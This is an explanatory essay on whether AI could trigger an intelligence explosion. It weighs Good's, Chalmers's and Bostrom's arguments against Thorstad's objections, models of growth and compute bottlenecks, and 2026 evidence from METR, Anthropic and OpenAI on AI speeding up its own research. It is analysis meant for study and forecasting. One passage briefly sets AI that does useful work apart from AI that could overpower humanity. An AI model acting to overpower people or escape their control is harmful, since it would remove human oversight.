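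A mathematical system can try thousands of approaches and have a computer quickly reject the bad ones. A wedding planner gets only one attempt, and no program can verify beforehand that the guests will get along. A proof found this way is therefore strong evidence about AI's ability on tasks whose results can be checked quickly and reliably, including a good deal of programming. Whether AI can speed up its own development depends partly on how much of AI research consists of such tasks.

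### Does Claude think like a mathematician?

A person would not write a 60,000-page argument full of unnecessary steps. Mathematicians keep proofs short partly because their memories and their readers' patience are limited, and Claude can ignore both limits. But the Lean code doesn't record how anyone found the proof, and human mathematicians also fill notebooks with detours that they leave out of the published paper. Comparing Claude's thinking with Alpöge's would require a record of Claude's working and, as with the rhyming couplet, some way to interfere with that working and see what changed.

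The purposes differ more clearly. Many mathematicians want a proof to explain why a theorem is true. The AI proof is correct, but it is unreadable and doesn't yet explain that to anybody. On the day of the announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a readable 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within hours, Torres reports, readers using AI models had found problems in the draft, which was apparently wrong.

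### Aeroplanes and birds

People who think that none of these differences matter often point out that aeroplanes fly without flapping. The example shows that a machine need not copy an animal's method to match its performance. But although aeroplanes are faster than birds and carry more, no airliner can land on a twig or forage for fuel, so the comparison is a much weaker argument that machines will match people at everything.

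Birds and aeroplanes are more alike than they look. Both stay up by pushing air downwards, and the Wright brothers developed their method of control partly from watching how buzzards twist their wings. They could leave out flapping with some confidence because they had measured lift in a wind tunnel and knew what a wing had to do. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, so nobody can say in advance which human features a machine can do without.

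Anyone who proposes a limit therefore has to show that some task requires the missing feature and that no substitute will do. A system without a body can't do plumbing unless it has a robot to control, but it evidently can do number theory. The lack of lasting learning is the best candidate for a limit, because people learn things in ten years at a job that they could never put into notes. Even so, it would limit only systems with fixed weights, unless someone could show that no machine can keep learning without losing what it already knows.

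## The argument for an intelligence explosion

The argument that AI progress will run away takes only a few sentences. Good's version, about an ultraintelligent machine that outdoes people at every intellectual activity, runs roughly as follows:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine would be better than any person at designing machines.
3. So it could design machines better than itself, and they could do the same.
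4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Laboratories build AI systems, and a machine that is better than any one person may still be worse than a laboratory of a thousand people. This gap in the argument is easy to close, since people could run a thousand copies of the machine. The last step has a more serious gap. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent more capable, that successor designs one 5 per cent more capable than itself, the next gain is 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. An explosion needs a further premise, that each gain in ability produces a large enough further gain. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow and left this premise unstated. Most of the serious dispute since then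 has been about whether the premise is true.

### From AI to AI++

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave the most careful version of the argument. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

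1. Unless a "defeater" intervenes, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will likewise follow soon after.
4. So, barring defeaters, superintelligence will arrive before too long.

A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion almost trivial. He set generous deadlines, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Earlier predictions were bolder. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later dropped.

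The unstated premise reappears in the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers defends it with his proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. A 10 per cent improvement would then lead to another 10 per cent, and after 73 generations the machines would be a thousand times as capable as the first. The thesis does not specify how long a generation takes.

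Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of their designers' working time, and the designers are programs that run on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In principle, either explosion could happen without the other.

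Vinge argues that people can't predict what minds far more capable than theirs will do, and that such minds would soon have the most influence on events, so people can't predict what happens after they arrive. His argument requires greater-than-human intelligence but not accelerating growth. It is doubtful how much the first premise covers, because people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster, for example, can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can easily predict who will win.

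### A model with three outcomes

A simple equation makes the unstated premise precise. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs for a given performance, so that doubling A halves the computing power required. If AI systems do all the research, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=g\,A^{1+e}$$

where A starts at 1 and g is the initial growth rate. The exponent e (an unknown quantity here, not the constant 2.718) combines two opposing effects. Better software supplies more research effort, and the remaining ideas are harder to find. If the extra effort outruns the rising difficulty, e is positive. If they cancel out, e is zero, and if difficulty wins, e is negative. Each doubling takes 2⁻ᵉ times as long as the one before it.

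In the table, g is 1 per year. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a similar estimate for recent progress in algorithms, a doubling every nine months, with wide margins of error.

| e | First doubling | Second doubling | Thousandfold gain | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 years | 0.56 years | 3.7 years | Infinite at 5 years |
| 0 | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 6.9 years | Steady doublings |
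| −0.25 | 0.76 years | 0.90 years | 18.5 years | Ever slower doublings, with no ceiling |

For e = 0.2, the solution is A = (1 − 0.2t)⁻⁵, with t in years. After four years, A is 0.2⁻⁵, or 3,125. After five years, the bracket is zero and the formula gives infinity.

After one year, software has improved by a factor of about 3.1, 2.7 or 2.4 in the three cases, so they would be hard to tell apart with noisy data. Showing that e is negative would refute the runaway, but even in this slowing case, software could improve a thousandfold in under twenty years.

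### The year of infinite population

The equation gives an infinite result after five years, which can't happen in reality. It treats e as fixed and leaves out everything else that research needs. Training a large model takes weeks or months, so the doubling time can't shrink to an afternoon unless someone finds a much faster way to train. A must also have a ceiling, because a chip performs a limited number of operations per second and any task has some most efficient program. Some factor missing from the equation must therefore have limited growth by the five-year mark at the latest. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out endless growth, but he doubts that human thought is anywhere near the physical limits.

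The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives an example of how extrapolating growth can fail in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to the world's population and found that it would become infinite in 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion. The curve reflected a real trend, as the population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but birth rates fell and growth slowed.

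Thorstad concludes that defenders of the singularity have to show that rapid growth would last, not just that it could start. A reader of Nicholas Kruus's *Summary* of the paper asked why a few days of explosive growth wouldn't be enough. Someone in the thread replied that a short burst would resemble population growth since 1800, which was impressive but hardly a break in history.

The faster growth is, the less time it needs to produce a large gain. If software followed the e = 0.2 curve for four years and then stopped improving, it would still be 3,125 times as efficient as at the start. Von Foerster's failed prediction shows that such curves stop holding before they reach infinity, which nobody disputes, but it doesn't show how far they hold.

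### Five reasons for doubt

For the sake of argument, Thorstad accepts that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow.

He begins with the burden of proof. The hypothesis is that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this very implausible before looking at the evidence, so the hypothesis would need strong evidence to be credible.

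Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easy ones are found first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry greatly increased its research. According to a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, research productivity fell eighteen-fold over that period. Thorstad adds that the difficulty lies in the problem, not the researcher, so artificial researchers would face it too.

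Bottlenecks could also limit an intelligence explosion. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. An explosion would need every important part of AI development to speed up, including the construction of chip factories and power stations.

Physical limits are a related worry. Chips overheat, the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. These limits are a good reason to expect growth to end eventually, but weak evidence about when. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that world energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

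The last objection is that better hardware brings weak returns in intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. That is roughly a 33-million-fold increase, and few people would say that computers' intelligence grew as much. Thorstad cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

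This result looks worse than it is because of the scales used to measure performance. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Thorstad wrote that nobody had offered a plausible measure on which performance grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, the length of task a system can complete, has since become a candidate. But he is right that "33 million times more intelligent" has no clear meaning, and defenders of the intelligence explosion would do well to avoid claims that depend on such comparisons.

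### Two arguments that fall short

Thorstad then examines the support for the unstated premise. Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality is that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single data point from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than him without being able to design a computer.

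Both criticisms are correct, but the first is more serious. One historical example can't show that the feedback will still be strong after fifty rounds, and rewording the argument doesn't change that. A defender can answer the second by dropping the word "intelligence" and talking only about the ability to do AI research.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) offers a more detailed model. The rate of improvement equals design effort, weighted by its quality, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, as in the e = 0 case above. Bostrom supposed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, which brings e to 1 once the machine does most of the design work. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9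 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

In support, Bostrom supposed that capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he said roughly matched the historical record. Thorstad objects that effort was far from constant, given the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

He is right about the effort, but the conclusion about hardware doesn't follow. The eighteen-fold figure is the increase in effort per doubling, while recalcitrance is the effort per additional unit. Over those 43 years, at one doubling every two years, transistors per chip rose about three million-fold, so a doubling at the end added about three million times as many transistors as one at the start. Even with eighteen times the effort per doubling, the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of roughly 165,000. The objection has to rely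 instead on the weak link between hardware and intelligence.

### How growth can accelerate while ideas get harder

The same figures show why an explosion is possible even if ideas get harder to find. An eighteen-fold rise in research effort over about 21 doublings means that each doubling needed about 14 per cent more effort than the last. If the chips had done the research, each doubling would have come sooner than the one before as long as doubling a chip's capacity increased research effort by more than 14 per cent, while a smaller increase would have slowed progress.

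In 1971 better chips added little to research effort, because people did the research. If AI systems do the research, doubling the computing power lets a laboratory run twice as many copies of them. No copy has to be cleverer than before, so chess ratings are not relevant here. The extra copies might get in one another's way, but they would have to waste most of their work to reduce the increase in research effort from 100 per cent to 14 per cent.

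Erdil and Besiroglu make the general point with a standard model of economic growth. They examine whether AI could raise world output by 30 per cent a year, about ten times the usual rate. In their model, growth accelerates if

$$\frac{\lambda}{\varphi}+\beta>1$$

Here φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, λ measures how much additional research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much output rises when the stock of machines grows, with AI workers counted as machines. Using Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the whole economy, growth in this model accelerates if β is above about 0.68. Economists usually expect doubling all physical inputs to roughly double output, which would make β about 1. In this model, the growing difficulty of finding ideas would therefore reduce the acceleration but not prevent it.

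This is a good reply to the claim that diminishing returns rule out an intelligence explosion, but it supports a slower explosion than Good's. A threshold of 0.68 implies that λ/φ is about 0.32 for the economy as a whole. If the stock of machines can't grow, β drops out and λ/φ alone has to exceed 1, which is far above 0.32. The acceleration in this model therefore depends on reinvesting output in more chips, factories and power stations, which take time to build.

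For chips alone, the figures above give a λ/φ of about 5. AI research on a fixed stock of computers would slow down if AI software is like the economy, and take off if it is like chips. We can't tell which it resembles from a general argument that ideas get harder to find, because they got harder to find in both.

### Who has to prove what

When the Global Priorities Institute posted Harris's *Summary* (2024) of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jaime Sevilla cited Erdil and Besiroglu and said that the paper didn't engage with such models. Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, that they were one of five reasons for scepticism, and that he was asking for an argument strong enough to overcome all five. He added that his paper was about a technological singularity, not an economic one. Matthew Barnett answered that the two are hard to separate,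 because economists generally regard technology as the main cause of long-run growth.

A reader of Kruus's *Summary* made a demand similar to Thorstad's, complaining that people make claims such as "AGI will solve cold fusion in 6 months" without arguments or caveats, and asking that they at least treat such claims as extraordinary. That seems fair, since some defenders do move from "nothing rules this out" to "this will probably happen". Good's "unquestionably" is an early example.

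Growth that keeps accelerating is extraordinary compared with the past century, but it looks less so compared with the past ten thousand years. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that growth rates have risen about thirty-fold since agriculture began. In the forum discussion, Thorstad said it was "deeply misleading" to call accelerating growth the historical norm, since there had only been jumps from slower modes of growth to faster ones. Ryan Greenblatt replied that this sounded very much like acceleration.

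Even the longer historical record offers only moderate support. Growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century, when population growth slowed. Erdil and Besiroglu count this as one new obstacle in a thirty-fold acceleration, and from that they calculate a 40 per cent chance that another would appear before growth sped up another tenfold. After looking at particular obstacles, they thought the true risk was lower. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even".

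That is well short of certainty, but far above the very low starting probability that Thorstad recommends. Other replies to the philosophical critics also fall in between. *Rebooting the Singularity*, co-written by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, combines evidence on machine learning with a growth model and concludes that the hypothesis still deserves serious attention. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but argues that self-improvement could credibly bring changes that matter for safety within a short time.

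### Do the researchers run out of computers?

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that past rates of software progress make such an explosion a real possibility. AI systems would improve AI software so quickly that progress would accelerate without any increase in the number of chips. If Eth and Davidson are right, the time it takes to build chip factories offers much less protection against a sudden change.

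The main objection is that AI research depends on experiments, which require computing power. Someone with an idea for a better training method typically trains one model with it and one without, then compares them. If a laboratory had a million AI systems that were excellent researchers but no additional chips, most of them would have to wait to run their experiments, and they would themselves be using chips that could have run experiments.

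Economists describe this kind of problem with a function that combines two inputs. Let L be research labour and C the computing power available for experiments, both set at 1 today. If they matter equally at the start, the rate of research is

$$R=\left(\tfrac12L^{\rho}+\tfrac12C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The number ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, the scarcer input limits the rate of research. With ρ at −1, a thousand times as much labour only doubles that rate, and adding even more labour cannot raise it further. With ρ at −0.2, the limit is 32 times today's rate. If ρ is zero or more, there is no limit.

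Estimates from other parts of the economy don't settle how much automation could speed up AI research. Erdil and Besiroglu quote a plausible range for how easily machines and workers can replace each other in the United States. If labour and computing in AI research fell within that range, computing would limit automated research to somewhere between about 1.8 and 100 times today's rate. The low end would be a useful productivity gain, while the high end would let a laboratory do a century's research in a year.

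In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure directly how easily research labour can replace computing. They compared how much OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on researchers and on computing from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model implied that labour could replace computing quite easily, so computing would not limit an intelligence explosion. A second model, which accounted for the growing size of the leading systems, implied that labour could hardly replace computing.

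An example shows why the two models give different results. Suppose a company triples its computing power while the amount needed to train a leading model rises ninefold. The company can then run only a third as many full-scale trials. Whether it can run more useful experiments than before or fewer depends on whether small trials are good enough. If a method that works on a small model usually works on a large one, better software reduces the computing power each useful experiment needs, and the bottleneck loosens as research goes on. The bottleneck tightens if important methods can be shown to work only at full scale.

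Defenders of the software explosion can also argue that better researchers would waste fewer experiments. They would choose more promising ideas, stop hopeless runs early and find errors before using any chips. This is plausible, since human researchers differ a great deal in how much they learn from a given amount of computing. But the savings have a limit, because even a perfectly chosen experiment uses some computing.

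Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle the matter, because they cover only four companies over ten years. None of those companies had anything like a thousand times its usual labour, so any forecast extrapolates far beyond the data. But the dispute does make the argument's unstated premise more specific. Software can improve itself at an accelerating rate on fixed hardware only while experiments need little enough computing power for the extra researchers to keep running them.

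### Research ability without humanlike thought

This reasoning doesn't depend on how the researchers think. Chalmers recognised this in 2010 and, for his argument, defined intelligence as only behaviour and dispositions to behave. He set aside Searle's and Block's objections because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world even if they weren't truly intelligent.

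One can go further and remove the word "intelligence" altogether:

1. AI systems will be able to do the work of the best AI research teams.
2. Some of what they discover will make AI systems better at AI research.
3. Each such gain will buy a large enough further gain.
4. Shortages of computing power, data and materials will not stop the process early.
5. So the research ability of AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate, at least for a while.

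None of these premises requires AI systems to think as people do, so pointing out that Claude adds numbers in an unusual way, or that a language model has no body, does not by itself dispute them. If a new training method halves the cost of a model, the saving is the same whether its inventor understood it, stumbled on it or tried ten thousand alternatives. A system that thinks differently might even find ideas that human researchers had overlooked for years.

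Differences between people and machines still matter if they affect the work. A system that doesn't retain what it learns, for example, may be a poor judge of which experiments are worth running, which is an objection to the first premise. The speed of checking also matters. A program can check a proof quickly, but finding out whether an idea for a large model works may take weeks of training. In both cases the sceptic has to identify a part of AI research that the system can't do, and the differences only suggest where to look.

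If an AI system does even one essential part of AI research badly, that part could limit all the rest. Uneven capability is therefore a better argument against a rapid explosion than against the usefulness of AI, because an explosion depends on the system's worst essential skill.

### The ladder from mouse to superintelligence

The popular story of the singularity goes beyond these five lines, and some of what it adds is vulnerable to the objection that machines are unlike us. It usually presents intelligence as a ladder, with a mouse near the bottom, a person some way up and a superintelligence far above. In this story, AI climbs the ladder rung by rung, passes us and is soon as far above us as we are above mice.

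Chalmers builds this picture into his definition of AI++, and he acknowledges that it assumes a measure that assigns a value to every system. The picture fits machines with uneven capabilities badly. A system can be far better than every person at chess or proof-finding and worse than a ten-year-old at something else, so it does not reach "the human level" at any single moment. Nor can the distance from a person to a mouse serve as a unit for measuring how far beyond us the system is.

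Some versions of the argument also assume that the first powerful AI would be a person in electronic form. Chalmers supports his first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would be an AI. Bostrom imagined that progress might become much easier after the first such simulation. A simulated brain would share our mixture of abilities, so we could reasonably judge its potential by asking what a great scientist could do at a thousand times normal speed. This comparison is much less reliable for a language model, because skills that go together in scientists may not go together in the model.

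The argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need to assume that machines have a humanlike desire to improve themselves, since a company can assign a system to develop its successor without the system wanting anything.

Without the ladder, a sharp rise in research ability wouldn't automatically mean that the same systems could win elections, run a hospital or outwit governments. Harris draws a related distinction between AI that can do most economically useful work and AI that can overpower all of humanity despite our efforts to resist. The models of growth are mainly about the first. A defender of the explosion argument can reply that systems superb at AI research could build others that were good at politics or medicine. That is plausible where practice takes few resources and results come quickly. In other fields the new systems would need patients, voters or years of experience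 to learn from, and doubling the number of researchers wouldn't double the supply of any of these.

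## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

An intelligence explosion requires each gain in AI research ability to lead to a large enough further gain. Outsiders had little data on whether AI was producing such gains until late 2026, when two sets of figures came out within two weeks. METR examined Anthropic's internal records and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. OpenAI reported that its coding agents, language models that write and run programs, still failed at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

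### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and training efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on agents. It also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic turned down a few requests for data.

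The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which covers only the uncertainty in the index's trend, because the index itself may be misleading. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two of METR's reasons why the figure might be too high. The index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

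The estimate depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Such a jump would raise one year's average without speeding up the next. But according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three more models between July and October and had not released them. Data from new models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5, and made a single jump much less plausible.

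Other people can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement. One reason to do so is that METR criticised Anthropic in May, when it reviewed the company's earlier report on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

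### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about that figure. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI the pace would have been about 1.2, so AI is making Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the pace has risen only to 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the same share gives a factor of about 1.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, although it thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025.

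The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano are more sceptical. According to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much AI contributed. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and small experiments. The two explanations may also overlap, because a company that pays for more agents to do research is both increasing an input and using AI to speed up research.

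Naam, a technologist and writer, adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. A company that is behind can adopt methods that others have already shown to work, but it loses this advantage once it takes the lead. OpenAI's figures give his argument some support. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI has progressed by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index. Epoch's estimate for the best models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The comparison is rough because the periods overlap and the two versions of the index may differ, but OpenAI's rate is 17 per cent higher, which is far less than double.

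Anthropic's staff report a much larger effect. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and a company doesn't move 12 times as fast because its employees do parts of their jobs 12 times as fast. People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster.

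When METR (2026) surveyed people about their own work in the spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times. The difference makes sense, because someone who can make ten charts in an afternoon will make some that nobody needs.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the amount of code instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output. In one simple model, output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the job. If that share is 40 per cent, eight times the code gives 8^0.4, or about 2.3 times the output. But this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before 2025,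 which is doubtful when a machine can write a thousand lines in a minute. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the agents' estimated rate of unaided success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that would take four to eight. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegate. As people learn what an agent is good at, they give it more of that work, and its success rate rises even if the agent stays the same.

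Average success rates also conceal large differences between tasks. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one. They succeeded at 29 per cent of tasks that involved building the environments in which models train, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If a project required writing some of that code, launching a training run and then monitoring it, an agent would complete all three steps unaided about 7 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.35 × 0.79), assuming the steps succeed or fail independently. But a person who fixes the first two steps can still leave the third to the agent, so agents can help a lot with projects they would rarely complete alone.

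People also supplied most of the important ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra's initial training. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 18 November, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had found key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. In later training and in safety monitoring, researchers still credited people with all the ideas they named.

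These accounts rely on memory, and researchers have some reason to remember the ideas as their own. But they also complained that agents lacked "research taste", the ability to tell which experiments are worth running, which fits the agents' low success rates on less routine work. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's safety rules define this threshold as equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the company's newest model than both a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. By that standard, AI is clearly speeding up research at OpenAI,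 but giving every researcher a good assistant is still far from fully automating the laboratory.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of what agents can do alone is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results. The curve has roughly this form:

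$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}$$

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the agent succeeds two-thirds of the time on 8-hour tasks and 80 per cent of the time on 4-hour tasks. These values are close to the ones for Claude Mythos Preview, the last model METR added to its chart, in May 2026. On the same curve, the agent succeeds 99 per cent of the time on tasks of about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one accurately.

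A 16-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work without supervision. The agent may finish the task in much less than 16 hours. The horizon also doesn't mean that the agent does half of each task or has an even chance at every one. GPT-5's horizon was about two and a quarter hours. On tasks near that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

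Ethan Mollick's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* calculates that METR's time horizon doubled eight times from GPT-4 to April 2026, from about 4 minutes to 17 hours. METR now warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable. METR (2026) reported that in January it raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but this was still too few to show where the best agents start to fail.

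Some forecasters use capability scores to extend the chart. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. By a similar method, Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that the best models can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such figures are extrapolations that depend on a relationship between two sets of benchmarks still holding for tasks that nobody has tested.

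### Sixteen minutes of real work

Naam mainly argues that these charts badly misrepresent real work. He estimates from OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google DeepMind that agents can complete 16-minute tasks 80 per cent of the time in OpenAI's own research, and 9-minute tasks in Google's. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long.

METR had already given several reasons to expect a gap. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a large body of code. An expert with that familiarity may finish a task up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors, so the same task would count as shorter if a company timed its own staff. METR's *Notes* also lists a study in which the people who maintained software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written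 changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Naam's numbers suggest that these problems are larger in AI research than METR's warnings implied.

One can check his estimate for OpenAI by applying METR's curve to the company's published success rates. The table below uses 2.8 hours for the two-to-four-hour tasks and 5.7 hours for the four-to-eight-hour tasks, the geometric mean of each range.

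| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50 per cent horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80 per cent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last figure agrees with Naam's, although he also adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. In the seven months from March to October, the 50 per cent horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is close to the benchmark trend. The 80 per cent horizon grew by less than a third. This calculation extrapolates from two data points to tasks much shorter than those in the data, and the mix of tasks changed over the period. But Naam also finds that the 80 per cent horizon at OpenAI has grown far more slowly than forecasts predicted.

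A plausible explanation is that some failures have little to do with the length of the task. A researcher may forget to mention a requirement, or a tool may break. If one task in six fails for reasons like these, the agent has to succeed at 96 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. Better models would then succeed at more long tasks for some time before the 80 per cent horizon rose much. Benchmark designers remove most such failures in advance, and on METR's tasks the two horizons have grown at similar rates.

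### How both findings can be true

An agent can save a lot of time even if it is unreliable. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, an agent succeeds 46 per cent of the time, and checking its work takes 20 minutes. If the person checks every attempt and does the task by hand when the agent fails, the average time is 20 minutes plus 54 per cent of three hours, or just under two hours. The person therefore works about one and a half times as fast as they would without the agent.

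The time saved depends on how long checking takes. In this example, the saving disappears if checking takes more than about 83 minutes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct. Researchers can avoid some of this extra work by delegating tasks that are easy to check, such as watching a training run for signs of trouble.

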